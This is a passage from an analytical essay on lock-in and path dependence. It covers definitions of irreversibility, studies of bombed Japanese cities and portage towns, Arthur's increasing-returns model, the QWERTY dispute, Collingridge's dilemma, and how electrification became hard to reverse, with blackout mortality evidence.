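Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take the probabilities to be those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows how such situations tend to develop, but who still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. If we used a person's own probabilities instead, learning more about a future that was already settled could look like lock-in. Nobody has the observer's knowledge, so any claim of lock-in is an estimate of what that observer would think.

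They reject an earlier definition from Ord's book *The Precipice*, which describes lock-in as a situation where key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". To apply this definition, we have to say who would make the change and what options they have, which is difficult if some of them were designed not to want the change. For example, an AI system might have the power to replace a constitution but never use it, because its makers gave it the goal of protecting that constitution. The change is then clearly improbable, but it is unclear whether it is impossible.

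"Practically irreversible" is ambiguous because it could describe a society that is unable to change course or one that is unwilling to. A definition based on probability avoids this ambiguity by treating both the same way. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that it also treats very different societies alike. One society might rashly fix its current opinions in place, while another might be unlikely to change its mind because it has thought carefully for centuries, though it remains open to new arguments. Both count as locked in, although most people would be far more worried about the first.

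The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), considers this the best definition available but doubts that lock-in forms a separate category. No clear line separates it from weaker kinds of path dependence, he argues, because nothing determines how much uncertainty is notable or how large a reduction is significant. A locked-in society may not even be static, since it could be confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust. He prefers to look for effects that meet three conditions:

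- They are path dependent, meaning that they could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
- They are extremely persistent and can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- They predictably affect the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

The light bulb does not meet the condition of path dependence. The QWERTY keyboard layout was contingent, but it will probably not last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. A delayed train may change who is alive in every later century, but it gives no reason to expect the future to be better or worse.

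The condition about predictable value matters most to someone deciding what to do. An event could permanently change the course of human life without meeting this condition if no one could foresee the result. Beckstead makes this point about Christianity, whose later influence no one could have predicted during the life of Jesus.

MacAskill applies the counterfactual test to extinction, which many people regard as the clearest case of a permanent effect. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are one half, our region would stay without a civilisation in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation exists here rather than whether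 one does. These numbers are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, and even if they were right, extinction would be no less final for humanity. Still, an irreversible event may change the long run less than it first appears.

A common objection to such claims is that history has been in constant flux, so the effects of any event will eventually fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. This analogy shows that flux can end, but it isn't evidence that it will. He also expects advanced AI to remove some causes of past flux, such as the deaths of rulers.

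### Bombed cities and old river towns

Economists have used data on where people live to study how long the effects of particular events last. This question is much narrower than the future of civilisation, but the data cover decades or centuries and allow comparisons between places.

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) studied 303 Japanese cities that had more than 30,000 people in 1925. Allied bombers attacked 66 cities in the Second World War, destroying almost half of their buildings, killing about 300,000 people and leaving 40% of the population homeless. Roughly 80% of the cities in the sample, including Kyoto, were almost untouched, so Davis and Weinstein could compare badly damaged cities with others in the same country. The heaviest attacks came within five months, which made the bombing an unusually clear case of a large but temporary shock.

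Three theories of city size differ on whether a city recovers after a war. If cities grow at random, a city that loses a third of its people has no special tendency to get them back, so it stays smaller than it would have been. If a city's size depends on lasting features such as a harbour or a plain, it should grow unusually fast after the war until it regains its old position. If size depends on the advantages of being near other people and firms, a large enough shock could permanently move activity elsewhere.

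Most of the bombed cities returned to their former place in the ranking within about 15 years. Government money seems unlikely to explain this, because spending directed at particular places was small and rural prefectures received more per destroyed building than urban ones. Davis and Weinstein later studied 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries and found that cities typically recovered even the same industries they had before the war.

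The bombing was irreversible for the people it killed, including at least 80,000 in a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945. Yet it did not change the long-run path of most cities, as measured by relative population. Measuring the survivors' health or the fate of particular families might lead to a different conclusion. The results also may not hold for every war, since Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, an article on the firebombing of Tokyo, describes the findings on the long-term social and economic effects of bombing as mixed.

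*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012), a study of American towns, seems to point the other way. It examines places where rapids or falls blocked river traffic and people had to carry boats and goods overland. Many of these places, including Richmond, Virginia, lie on the fall line, a geological boundary in the south-eastern United States that marks the last rapids before the sea. The traffic attracted traders, and the falls later powered factories.

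Bleakley and Lin found that old portage sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest were still important centres long after their original advantage had become obsolete. Few people now carry boats around waterfalls, and factories no longer need to be beside them. If only present natural advantages mattered, these sites should have lost whatever growth they owed to the falls. Bleakley and Lin interpret this as path dependence. People had already built houses, roads and businesses there, and others had reasons to settle near them.

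The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. In both, cities stayed where they were, in one case after bombers had destroyed much of them and in the other after their original purpose had disappeared, but the studies differ over the reason. Davis and Weinstein emphasise lasting geographical advantages. They found a correlation of 0.76 between the population densities of Japanese regions in 1600 and in 1998, although Japan had industrialised and its population had grown almost tenfold. But people might return to a ruined city because they expect others to return, rather than because the site is naturally better.

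Research on Hiroshima lends some support to this alternative. The atomic bomb destroyed the city's centre and spared the outskirts, yet *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that the city's layout returned to its pre-war state within five years. In the study's economic model, the benefits of density itself play an important role. If that is right, rapid recovery can be a sign of path dependence, because a layout that began partly by chance may be strong enough to survive a nuclear attack. The bombing studies show that a large shock can fail to change a path, but not that the path was inevitable.

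Path dependence in one place also does not imply path dependence for a whole country. Without the falls at Richmond, the people who settled there might have built a similar city fifty miles away. The map would look different, but the number of people living in cities and how well they lived might be almost the same.

Research that links present differences between places to events in the distant past can also overstate the strength of its statistical evidence. *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, a 2019 paper by the economist Morgan Kelly, points out that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so they do not provide independent evidence. In an extreme case, 200 districts might fall into ten regions, each made up of identical districts. A researcher who treated them as 200 separate observations would have only ten, and would underestimate the standard error by a factor of about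 4.5, the square root of 20, so a result that looked overwhelming could easily be chance.

Two unrelated variables can appear closely related only because each is similar in neighbouring places. Defenders of this research can reply that statisticians can correct for this similarity, and that comparing places within the same region reduces the problem. They can also fairly say that a weak statistical test does not show that the past had no effect.

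The criticism applies less directly to the Japanese study, which follows the same cities before and after a sudden shock. It applies more to the portage study because that study compares places with each other. But the portage sites lie at specific points where rivers meet rapids, and a broad similarity between neighbouring counties would not by itself produce a town at each of them.

Both studies also rely on comparisons with unaffected places. Davis and Weinstein compared bombed cities with cities that the bombers never reached, and Bleakley and Lin compared portage sites with other places on the same rivers. If AI spreads everywhere, no unaffected places will be left for comparison, so estimates of the path without AI will have to come from theory and from evidence about earlier technologies.

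## How a technology becomes hard to abandon

Technological lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use because switching away from it has become too costly or too hard to coordinate. Similarly, the towns beside old portage sites lasted long after anyone needed to carry a boat around the falls, because people had built houses and businesses there.

A technology can become hard to abandon in several ways, which differ in what a reversal would require. It may become more useful as more people adopt it. Essential services may come to depend on it. Anyone who gives it up alone may lose out to rivals who keep it. People may still know how to rebuild it after scrapping the equipment. Large institutions may also exist to run it.

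### Increasing returns to adoption

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more worthwhile to each new user as the number of users grows. Sometimes this happens because engineers learn from experience and improve the technology, and sometimes because people benefit from using the same thing as everyone else. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

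*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a simple model of how a whole market can become committed to one technology. The better-known version is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time, in an order nobody knows in advance. Each chooses the technology that gives them more at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B.

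To illustrate with invented numbers, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| S-agent | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first, every R-agent chooses A and every S-agent chooses B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, as if by coin toss. An S-agent will choose A only if 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens once A leads by more than 20. From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B never sells another unit. If B gets more than 20 ahead instead, every later buyer chooses B.

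*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* calculates the critical lead by dividing the strength of the S-agents' preference (2) by the benefit from each earlier adopter (0.1), which gives 20. If each earlier adopter added 0.5 instead, a lead of more than 4 would be enough.

In this example each technology starts with an even chance of winning, and the market locks in to one of them after 441 purchases on average. If A happens to get seven purchases ahead, its chance rises to two in three. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes still couldn't predict the winner, because the outcome depends on the order in which buyers arrive. Arthur calls details like this order "historical small events".

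He contrasts this with diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers run out of good places for dams. Buyers then move toward whichever of two competing technologies has fallen behind, and both survive.

In the model, reversal also costs more the longer it is delayed. Suppose a government wants to move the market from A to B and pays each new buyer just enough to choose B. If it begins when A's lead reaches 21, it will spend about 43 units before B has a locked-in lead of its own, compared with about 52,000 if it waits for another thousand purchases. A flat subsidy of 5 units per buyer would move the market to B in the first case but have no effect in the second.

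Governments sometimes want to keep two competing technologies in use, such as road and rail freight. Arthur concludes that a small subsidy won't revive the one that has lost, while a large one may shift the whole market to it and drive out the other.

But the model leaves out several ways of escaping a dominant technology. Its buyers can't wait, form expectations about what others will do, or agree to switch together, and no third technology arrives later that is much better than both. Real users do sometimes switch together, as when Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967, although no driver could safely have switched alone. If increasing returns are the only obstacle, a reversal mainly requires an authority that can make everyone move at once and is willing to pay for it.

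### The QWERTY dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard layout the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop the typebars, the levers that strike the paper, from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. The top row contained all the letters a salesman needed to type the brand name, TYPE WRITER.

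QWERTY's lead was small at first. By David's estimate, America had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and other inventors were finding ways to avoid the jamming altogether. The home row of the rival "Ideal" keyboard had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

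David attributes the persistence of Remington's layout to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used that layout from the start. A typist's skill was valuable only on a machine with the layout they had learned, and the cost of the whole system fell as more offices and typists used the same one. Because learning a new layout was expensive for typists and manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

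In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a keyboard layout they believed was much faster than QWERTY. David reports that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. He concludes that competition had driven the industry into "the wrong system".

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. The Navy study compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 who received extra training on QWERTY, according to an article on the website of the Independent Institute, an American think tank. The Dvorak typists did better, but the official report doesn't show whether the experiment had proper controls. Three ergonomics studies put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, far below the 20–40% in the Apple advertisement that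 David quoted.

Other research has mostly contradicted David. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) found that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory experiments and never succeeded, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. But a laboratory can't reproduce decades of training and investment, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. David answered his critics in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), but they seem to have the better case on the keyboard itself. For most office workers, a gain of a few per cent might not be worth weeks of slow typing while they learn a new layout.

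### Three degrees of path dependence

In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that economists had been using "path dependence" for three different claims:

- **First-degree path dependence:** An early choice shapes what happens later, but nothing is lost. Someone who happens to part his hair on the left may do so for life and be perfectly happy.
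- **Second-degree path dependence:** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative and is costly to change, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third-degree path dependence:** The result is worse than a feasible alternative, and people knew or could have known enough to get the better result.

Only third-degree path dependence means that a market has made an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, and they explain why with one of Arthur's own examples. The first person to adopt technology A gets 10, while the first to adopt technology B gets only 4, but B improves faster and becomes better once more than thirty people use it. If buyers know this and expect many others to join, they can choose B from the beginning. If nobody knows it, choosing A is bad luck. If only a few people know it, they could profit. For example, the owner of B could sell it cheaply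 to the first buyers and recover the loss from later ones.

This is a good reply where somebody owns the better technology, but it is weaker where nobody does or where the benefits go to someone else. David points out that a business had little reason to retrain its typists, because they could take their new skill to another employer.

Liebowitz and Margolis also examine the video recorder, which people often cite as a market that chose the worse product. Sony introduced Betamax in April 1975 with a paperback-sized cassette that held one hour of recording. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, so it could always offer a better combination of playing time and picture quality. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then RCA began selling four-hour VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. Sony's early lead did not protect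 it from a product that suited buyers better. VHS in turn lost its dominance when people moved to discs.

The QWERTY dispute is about whether people are stuck with an *inferior* technology. Both sides accept that nearly everyone uses QWERTY and that this is unlikely to change soon. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone need only this weaker point, and they say they use "lock-in" without judging whether the path is good or bad.

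The two questions can even have opposite answers. If David was right that retraining pays for itself in ten days, a government could replace QWERTY quite easily and even make a profit, so the keyboard would be a bad example of practically irreversible change. If his critics are right, people keep QWERTY because switching isn't worth the trouble, and it may last much longer. A technology that serves its users well is often harder to abandon than one that serves them badly.

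So the critics' success gives little reassurance to somewho fears lock-in. The critics argue that markets rarely make avoidable mistakes, but that doesn't mean people can undo the mistakes they make. Under second-degree path dependence, a society may deeply regret its choice and still find that changing course is not worthwhile.

### Dependence and rivalry

The harm from losing a technology depends on whether people still have another way to do the job. If every QWERTY keyboard vanished overnight, office work would be disrupted for about a month. Losing electricity would be much worse, because hospitals and other essential services could not do their work without it.

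The alternative to a technology usually disappears gradually. A hospital that moves from paper to electronic records might keep the paper files as a backup for the first few months. Later it might turn the file room into a ward, hire nurses who have never used the old system, and take on more patients than clerks could handle on paper. Going back would then mean rebuilding the paper system before switching off the computers, even though nobody decided to make the change irreversible.

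Whether a technology counts as irreversible therefore depends heavily on how much time is allowed for reversing it. The hospital could not return to paper by tomorrow without putting patients at risk, but it might do so over five years at a tolerable cost. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test sets no time limit within which a motivated group must be able to act. If the test assumes sudden withdrawal, almost every essential technology will look irreversible.

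Rivalry creates a different problem, because a group may be able to live without a technology but not be able to let its rivals have it alone. This resembles the problem of a shared standard, since in both cases nobody wants to go first. The following invented payoffs for two parties show where they differ:

| Situation | Both keep the technology | Only one gives it up | Both give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
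| Shared standard | 2 each | 0 for the one that gives it up, 1 for the other | 3 each |
| Rivalry | 2 each | 0 for the one that gives it up, 4 for the other | 3 each |

In both situations, the two parties would be better off giving up the technology together. With a shared standard, they only need to agree on a date. Neither has a reason to return to the technology afterwards, since that would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1.

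A rival that secretly goes back to the technology gets 4 instead of 3, so an agreement also needs inspections and penalties. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty must be more than 2 units to remove the temptation. The agreement must keep working for as long as the temptation lasts and include everyone who could gain from cheating. This problem arises with military technologies such as nuclear weapons, but two companies that would both prefer to spend less on a costly new system can also face it.

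### Knowledge that remains

People can destroy machines faster than they can forget how to build them. If a country closes its last factory for some product but keeps the designs and the engineers, it can start making the product again. It would lose that ability for good only if the knowledge disappeared or someone permanently controlled the materials and equipment needed to use it.

But knowing how to make a technology does not keep it in use. Arthur describes a "fossil record" of discarded technologies. One clock in Florence cathedral, made in 1433, had hands that turned anticlockwise, and any clockmaker could build another today. Petrol cars gained a small lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, which was enough for them to win out over steam, although buyers in 1904 could still choose from dozens of steam car designs. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam system could weigh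 about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Arthur warns that these engineering estimates may be too optimistic, but knowledge of how to build steam cars survived without bringing them back.

Knowing how to build a technology makes it hard to abandon mainly when rivals could build it too. A government that has scrapped a weapon may worry that another government could rebuild it in secret, and decide to keep its own factories ready. When nobody has much to gain from a technology, people can know exactly how it works and leave it unused for centuries.

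### Institutions and momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electric power, used the term "technological momentum" to describe how technical systems become harder to change as they grow and age. He used "system" to mean the machines together with the companies, engineers, investors, laws and training colleges that go with them. The people involved in a young system can change its design and purpose fairly easily. Once the system is mature, their careers, money and habits depend on it, and it has more influence on them than they have on it.

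David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, explains some of this persistence. Shared experience lets people predict what others will do, so they can work together without central direction. An organisation also needs common codes and channels of communication, which, like durable equipment, take time to build and are hard to replace. Someone who wants to abandon the technology must therefore remove the machines, find other work for the people who run it, rewrite the laws, and build a new organisation that may take years to function as well as the old one.

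Nuclear energy shows how long institutions may have to manage a technology's effects. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible if a society can stop developing and deploying it and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. A country that closes all its reactors has met the first condition, but it must still look after radioactive waste that remains dangerous for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle.

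A chapter of Bergen's thesis, which also appeared as *Reversible Experiments* (2016), applies the test to deep underground disposal of this waste. It concludes that disposal fails both parts of the test, because decades of policy have made the plan hard to stop and burying the waste would make it harder to eliminate the radioactivity if someone later found a way.

The metaphor of momentum can make institutions sound more powerful than they are. Hughes thought that a big enough shock from outside could deflect even a large system. Institutions that oppose change are also often unwilling rather than unable to make it. The managers of a power company may fight a bill that would close their plants, then carry it out competently once it becomes law. A regulator that has supervised a technology for years may even be the organisation best placed to remove it safely.

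### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, so many people and institutions depend on it that change has become slow and expensive.

In the example from Arthur's model, a government could reverse the market for about 43 units at the moment of lock-in. Typically, only a few hundred people would have bought either product by then, which may be too few for anyone to notice a rare side effect. After another thousand buyers, the harm might be obvious, but reversal would cost about 52,000 units.

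Waiting for evidence can therefore be risky, because people gradually lose the chance to change course while they learn. Banning every technology whose effects are uncertain would avoid this problem but would also give up the benefits. Collingridge preferred technologies that people could easily correct if the choice turned out to be wrong. Bergen similarly recommends treating the introduction of a technology as a social experiment that people must be prepared to end.

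Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency rather than a law. Some harms are foreseeable before the first sale, and some technologies remain easy to change after everyone understands them. A technology can also become easier to change over time, for example when a good substitute appears. And if people have early warning and still do nothing, the problem is a lack of political will, which the dilemma does not explain.

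### Who says it is too late?

Any claim that a technology has passed the point of no return depends partly on who made the decisions and when. Hommels and Egyedi (2010), in *Beyond the 'point of no return'*, studied the Dutch emergency services' move to Tetra, a European digital radio standard that police, ambulance crews and fire brigades use. The Netherlands became involved in about 1992. The government did not officially decide to launch the national network, C2000, until November 2001, but Hommels and Egyedi argue that the project had already passed the point of no return in the mid-1990s.

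Hommels and Egyedi call this "constructed irreversibility" because it resulted from a series of choices by the Dutch government. They argue that the ministers who formally approved the network in 2001 were confirming what earlier decisions had largely settled. Different choices in the early 1990s might have left the ministers with a real alternative. Hommels and Egyedi also discuss advantages of irreversibility in the project and do not treat it simply as a failure.

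Their study of how decisions created irreversibility also gives a reason to be careful when interested parties say a technology can no longer be abandoned. A supplier that has won the first contract, or an official who has defended the project for years, would benefit if everyone believed it was too late to turn back. Such a claim can be false at first and become true because others believe it. Rival suppliers stop bidding, engineers stop working on alternatives, and users start training on the new system. Arthur noted that expectations about which standard will prevail can be self-fulfilling even with very little basis.

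One way to check the claim is to ignore the money already spent. Suppose a government has spent €600 million on a radio network and needs another €400 million to finish it. Cancelling the contracts would cost €50 million, and an equally good alternative would cost €300 million. The €600 million is gone either way, so switching would cost €350 million, which is €50 million less than finishing the network. Officials may feel, and tell parliament, that they have gone too far to stop, but they would be wrong on these figures.

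## Electrification as the main historical case

The idea that some technologies are practically irreversible relies heavily on the example of electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that eliminating electricity would be catastrophic because it would disrupt healthcare, international trade and other essential functions. They cite no evidence for this, probably because it seems obvious. The claim is still worth testing because the record of electrification covers more than a century and shows how people came to depend on electricity.

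### How electricity spread in the United States

According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. The technology spread slowly, and by 1899 only 3% of American homes and 8% of urban ones had electric lighting (David, 1990).

| Years | Electric share of factories' capacity to drive machinery | Homes with electricity | Farms with electricity |
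|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 3% | Hardly any |
| 1919–20 | Just over 50% | 35% | 2% |
| 1929–30 | Nearly 80% | 68% | 10% |

The later figures for homes and farms come from the Census Bureau's historical statistics. Private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to scattered farmhouses. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and nearly four-fifths by 1950. Many American families lived without electricity for more than half a century after Edison's first customers got it.

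### Why the productivity gains took forty years

David wrote when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. He replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. He argued that owners had to reorganise their factories before electricity could make much difference.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

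At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some began using several motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines. The final step was "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and made the shafts unnecessary.

Fuel savings were small. Devine reports that driving machines in groups typically used 20 to 25% less coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1%. Owners gained much more from changing the layout. Without shafts overhead, they could arrange machines in the order of the work, install travelling cranes and put up lighter buildings. F. B. Crocker, a professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those were the manufacturers' own estimates and may be too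 high, but even a much smaller rise in output would have outweighed the fuel savings.

To get the full benefit of electrification, an owner often had to build a new factory. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that this was unprofitable while the old steam and water-powered plants were still serviceable. The real price of electricity from utilities also did not fall substantially until after about 1914, and between 1899 and 1909 factories generated their own power for 60 to 70% of their motor capacity.

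The gains were large when they came. American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups improved faster than in the previous decade, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

Electricity was probably not the only common cause. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had stopped during the First World War, and that Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more from each worker just as electricity made this easier, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the improvement. Some economists also doubt that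 the effect was general. In *Engines of Power*, a study of electricity's military effects, Ding and Dafoe (2021) cite research on five industrial countries that casts doubt on the productivity benefits of electrification, although they think later work on patents supports the case for those benefits.

### When electricity became irreversible

The United States could have given up electricity in 1899 with modest disruption. Most factories would have run as before, and the few homes with electric light could have gone back to gas or oil lamps. Even in 1909, when electric motors accounted for a quarter of factories' drive capacity, many owners generated their own power with a steam engine on the premises and could have reconnected it to the shafts that drove their machines. A shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962, with an electric motor turning them.

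Unit drive removed this option, because an owner who had built a factory with no shafts and no steam engine could not return to steam without rebuilding it. The reorganisation that finally made electricity productive also made it hard to abandon. In American industry, most of this reorganisation happened in the 1920s.

Households came to depend on electricity later. Ding and Dafoe report that during the First World War, the US government restricted civilian uses of electricity in important industrial centres so that arms factories could have more. Officials evidently thought civilians could manage with less. In 1930, nine in ten US farms still had no electricity.

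Electrification probably became irreversible for the United States as a whole some time between 1930 and 1950. By the end of that period nearly every home had electricity, and people had organised food storage, water supply and medicine around it. This is a judgement, since nobody measured how much harm losing electricity would have done in any given year. The date also varied widely within the country, because electrification took about seventy years. A factory owner in Pittsburgh passed the point of no return long before a farmer in Mississippi did.

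### What happens when the power fails

Blackouts provide the most direct evidence of what people would lose. On 14 August 2003, a power failure affected 55 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, including all of New York City. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated how many New Yorkers would normally have died on the days of the blackout, using a statistical model based on data from 1987 to 2005 and adjusted for weather and season.

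Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%). The interval is wide because few people die in accidents on any one day. Deaths from disease rose by 25% (12% to 41%), and the two increases together came to about 90 extra deaths. The risk of death stayed elevated throughout the month, so the victims were probably not just people who would have died a few days later anyway.

The blackout could kill people in many ways. Water pumps failed in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Lifts and underground trains stopped, ambulances took longer to answer calls, and pharmacies closed. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues linked a rise in emergency calls and hospital visits to the failure of people's breathing equipment. Many people are still exposed to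 this danger, since 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, which lasted about ten hours in mild weather, seems to have been less deadly. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated how many people would have died without the blackout, using the most accurate of three models trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days (95% credible interval 28 to 300) and found no clear increase in Portugal. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the Spanish total.

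But over the full week, the increase in Spain was no longer distinguishable from zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died slightly earlier than they would have otherwise. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's official monitoring system to estimate 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more. They also found similar excesses in earlier years, when the power had not failed. A ten-hour blackout in a rich country may therefore kill a hundred or more people, but the Spanish data alone don't prove it.

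Short blackouts are a poor guide to long ones, because people can live for a day on stored water, charged batteries and the food in the refrigerator. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited almost a year to be reconnected. The government's first official death count was 64.

Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of 2017, with a wide interval of 793 to 8,498. The households had gone without electricity for 84 days on average, and the researchers attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. A George Washington University team used death records instead and estimated 2,975 extra deaths by February 2018 (2,658 to 3,290), a figure the government adopted.

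| Event | Time without power | Estimated extra deaths | Extra deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | One to two days | About 90 | About 11 |
| Spain, 2025 | About ten hours | 167 over three days | About 4 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months for many people | 2,975 over about six months | About 900 |

The hurricane also blocked roads and cut off water and telephones, so the Puerto Rican figure includes much more than the effects of losing power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* comes closer to isolating those effects by comparing Florida nursing homes that lost power during Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. It reports that residents of homes that lost power were roughly 25% more likely to die within seven days and about 10% more likely to die within thirty. Those homes may also have suffered more storm damage, but the result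 suggests that losing power is itself dangerous for frail people.

At Puerto Rico's rate, a country of 340 million people would lose about 300,000 in six months. This estimate could be too high, since the storm caused some of the deaths directly. But Puerto Rico still had generators and fuel, and it received help from a mainland that still had power. If electricity disappeared everywhere, refineries and fuel pumps would stop, so most hospital generators would soon run out of diesel. Cities would lose their water supply and much of their food. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are almost certainly right that suddenly losing electricity would be catastrophic.

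None of this shows what would happen if people gave up electricity over fifty years. In 1900 the world supported about 1.6 billion people with almost no electricity, and around 700 million live without it today. But the world now has more than 8 billion people, and those without electricity still benefit from vaccines, fertiliser and other goods that electrified economies produce. Nobody knows how many people a world without electricity could support. Most people might survive a slow withdrawal, but they would have to want it, and no large group does.

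### Places where the supply keeps failing

Cuba, Lebanon and North Korea have had unreliable electricity for years. If it were possible to gradually learn to live without electricity, people in these countries should have made some progress.

Cuba's national grid has collapsed repeatedly since October 2024, and between collapses many provinces have had power for only part of the day. The main causes are old power stations and a shortage of fuel. When the power goes out, food spoils, pumps stop, and some people go back to cooking on charcoal or wood because they have no choice. They use their electric appliances again as soon as the power returns, and protesters have demanded more electricity.

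In Lebanon, an economic crisis left the state electricity company unable to buy enough fuel, and from 2021 it often supplied only a few hours of power a day. Those who could afford it bought electricity from neighbourhood diesel generators, at much higher prices, or put solar panels on their roofs. Poorer families went without power for much of the day. The Lebanese have partly abandoned their national grid, but they still use electricity. A household with its own panels is like the American factories that generated their own power in 1905.

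North Korea had the most severe collapse. It lost access to cheap Soviet oil at the start of the 1990s, and its power output fell sharply. Farms depended on electric pumps for irrigation and on an energy-intensive industry for fertiliser. The famine that followed killed several hundred thousand people, and some estimates are much higher. Floods, the loss of food imports and the government's own policies also contributed, so the deaths cannot all be attributed to the loss of electricity. Thirty years later, many North Korean households use small solar panels to run lights and telephones.

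These countries still depend on electricity and suffer when they don't have enough of it. None has reversed electrification. They also never lost electricity completely, so they show that a society can survive for decades with a small and unreliable supply. The catastrophe that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone predict would require a society to lose nearly all its electricity, although a person who needs a ventilator may still die in a power cut of a few hours.

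### Would electricity have come anyway?

No single inventor of electrical equipment seems to pass the counterfactual test. Joseph Swan demonstrated a working light bulb in England in 1879, the same year Edison did in New Jersey. Werner von Siemens, Charles Wheatstone and Samuel Alfred Varley all announced the self-exciting dynamo, which made large-scale generation practical, within a few months of each other in 1866 and 1867. Galileo Ferraris in Italy and Nikola Tesla in the United States independently developed alternating-current motors and made their work public in 1888. If any one of these people had chosen another career, the world would probably have electrified a few years later at most.

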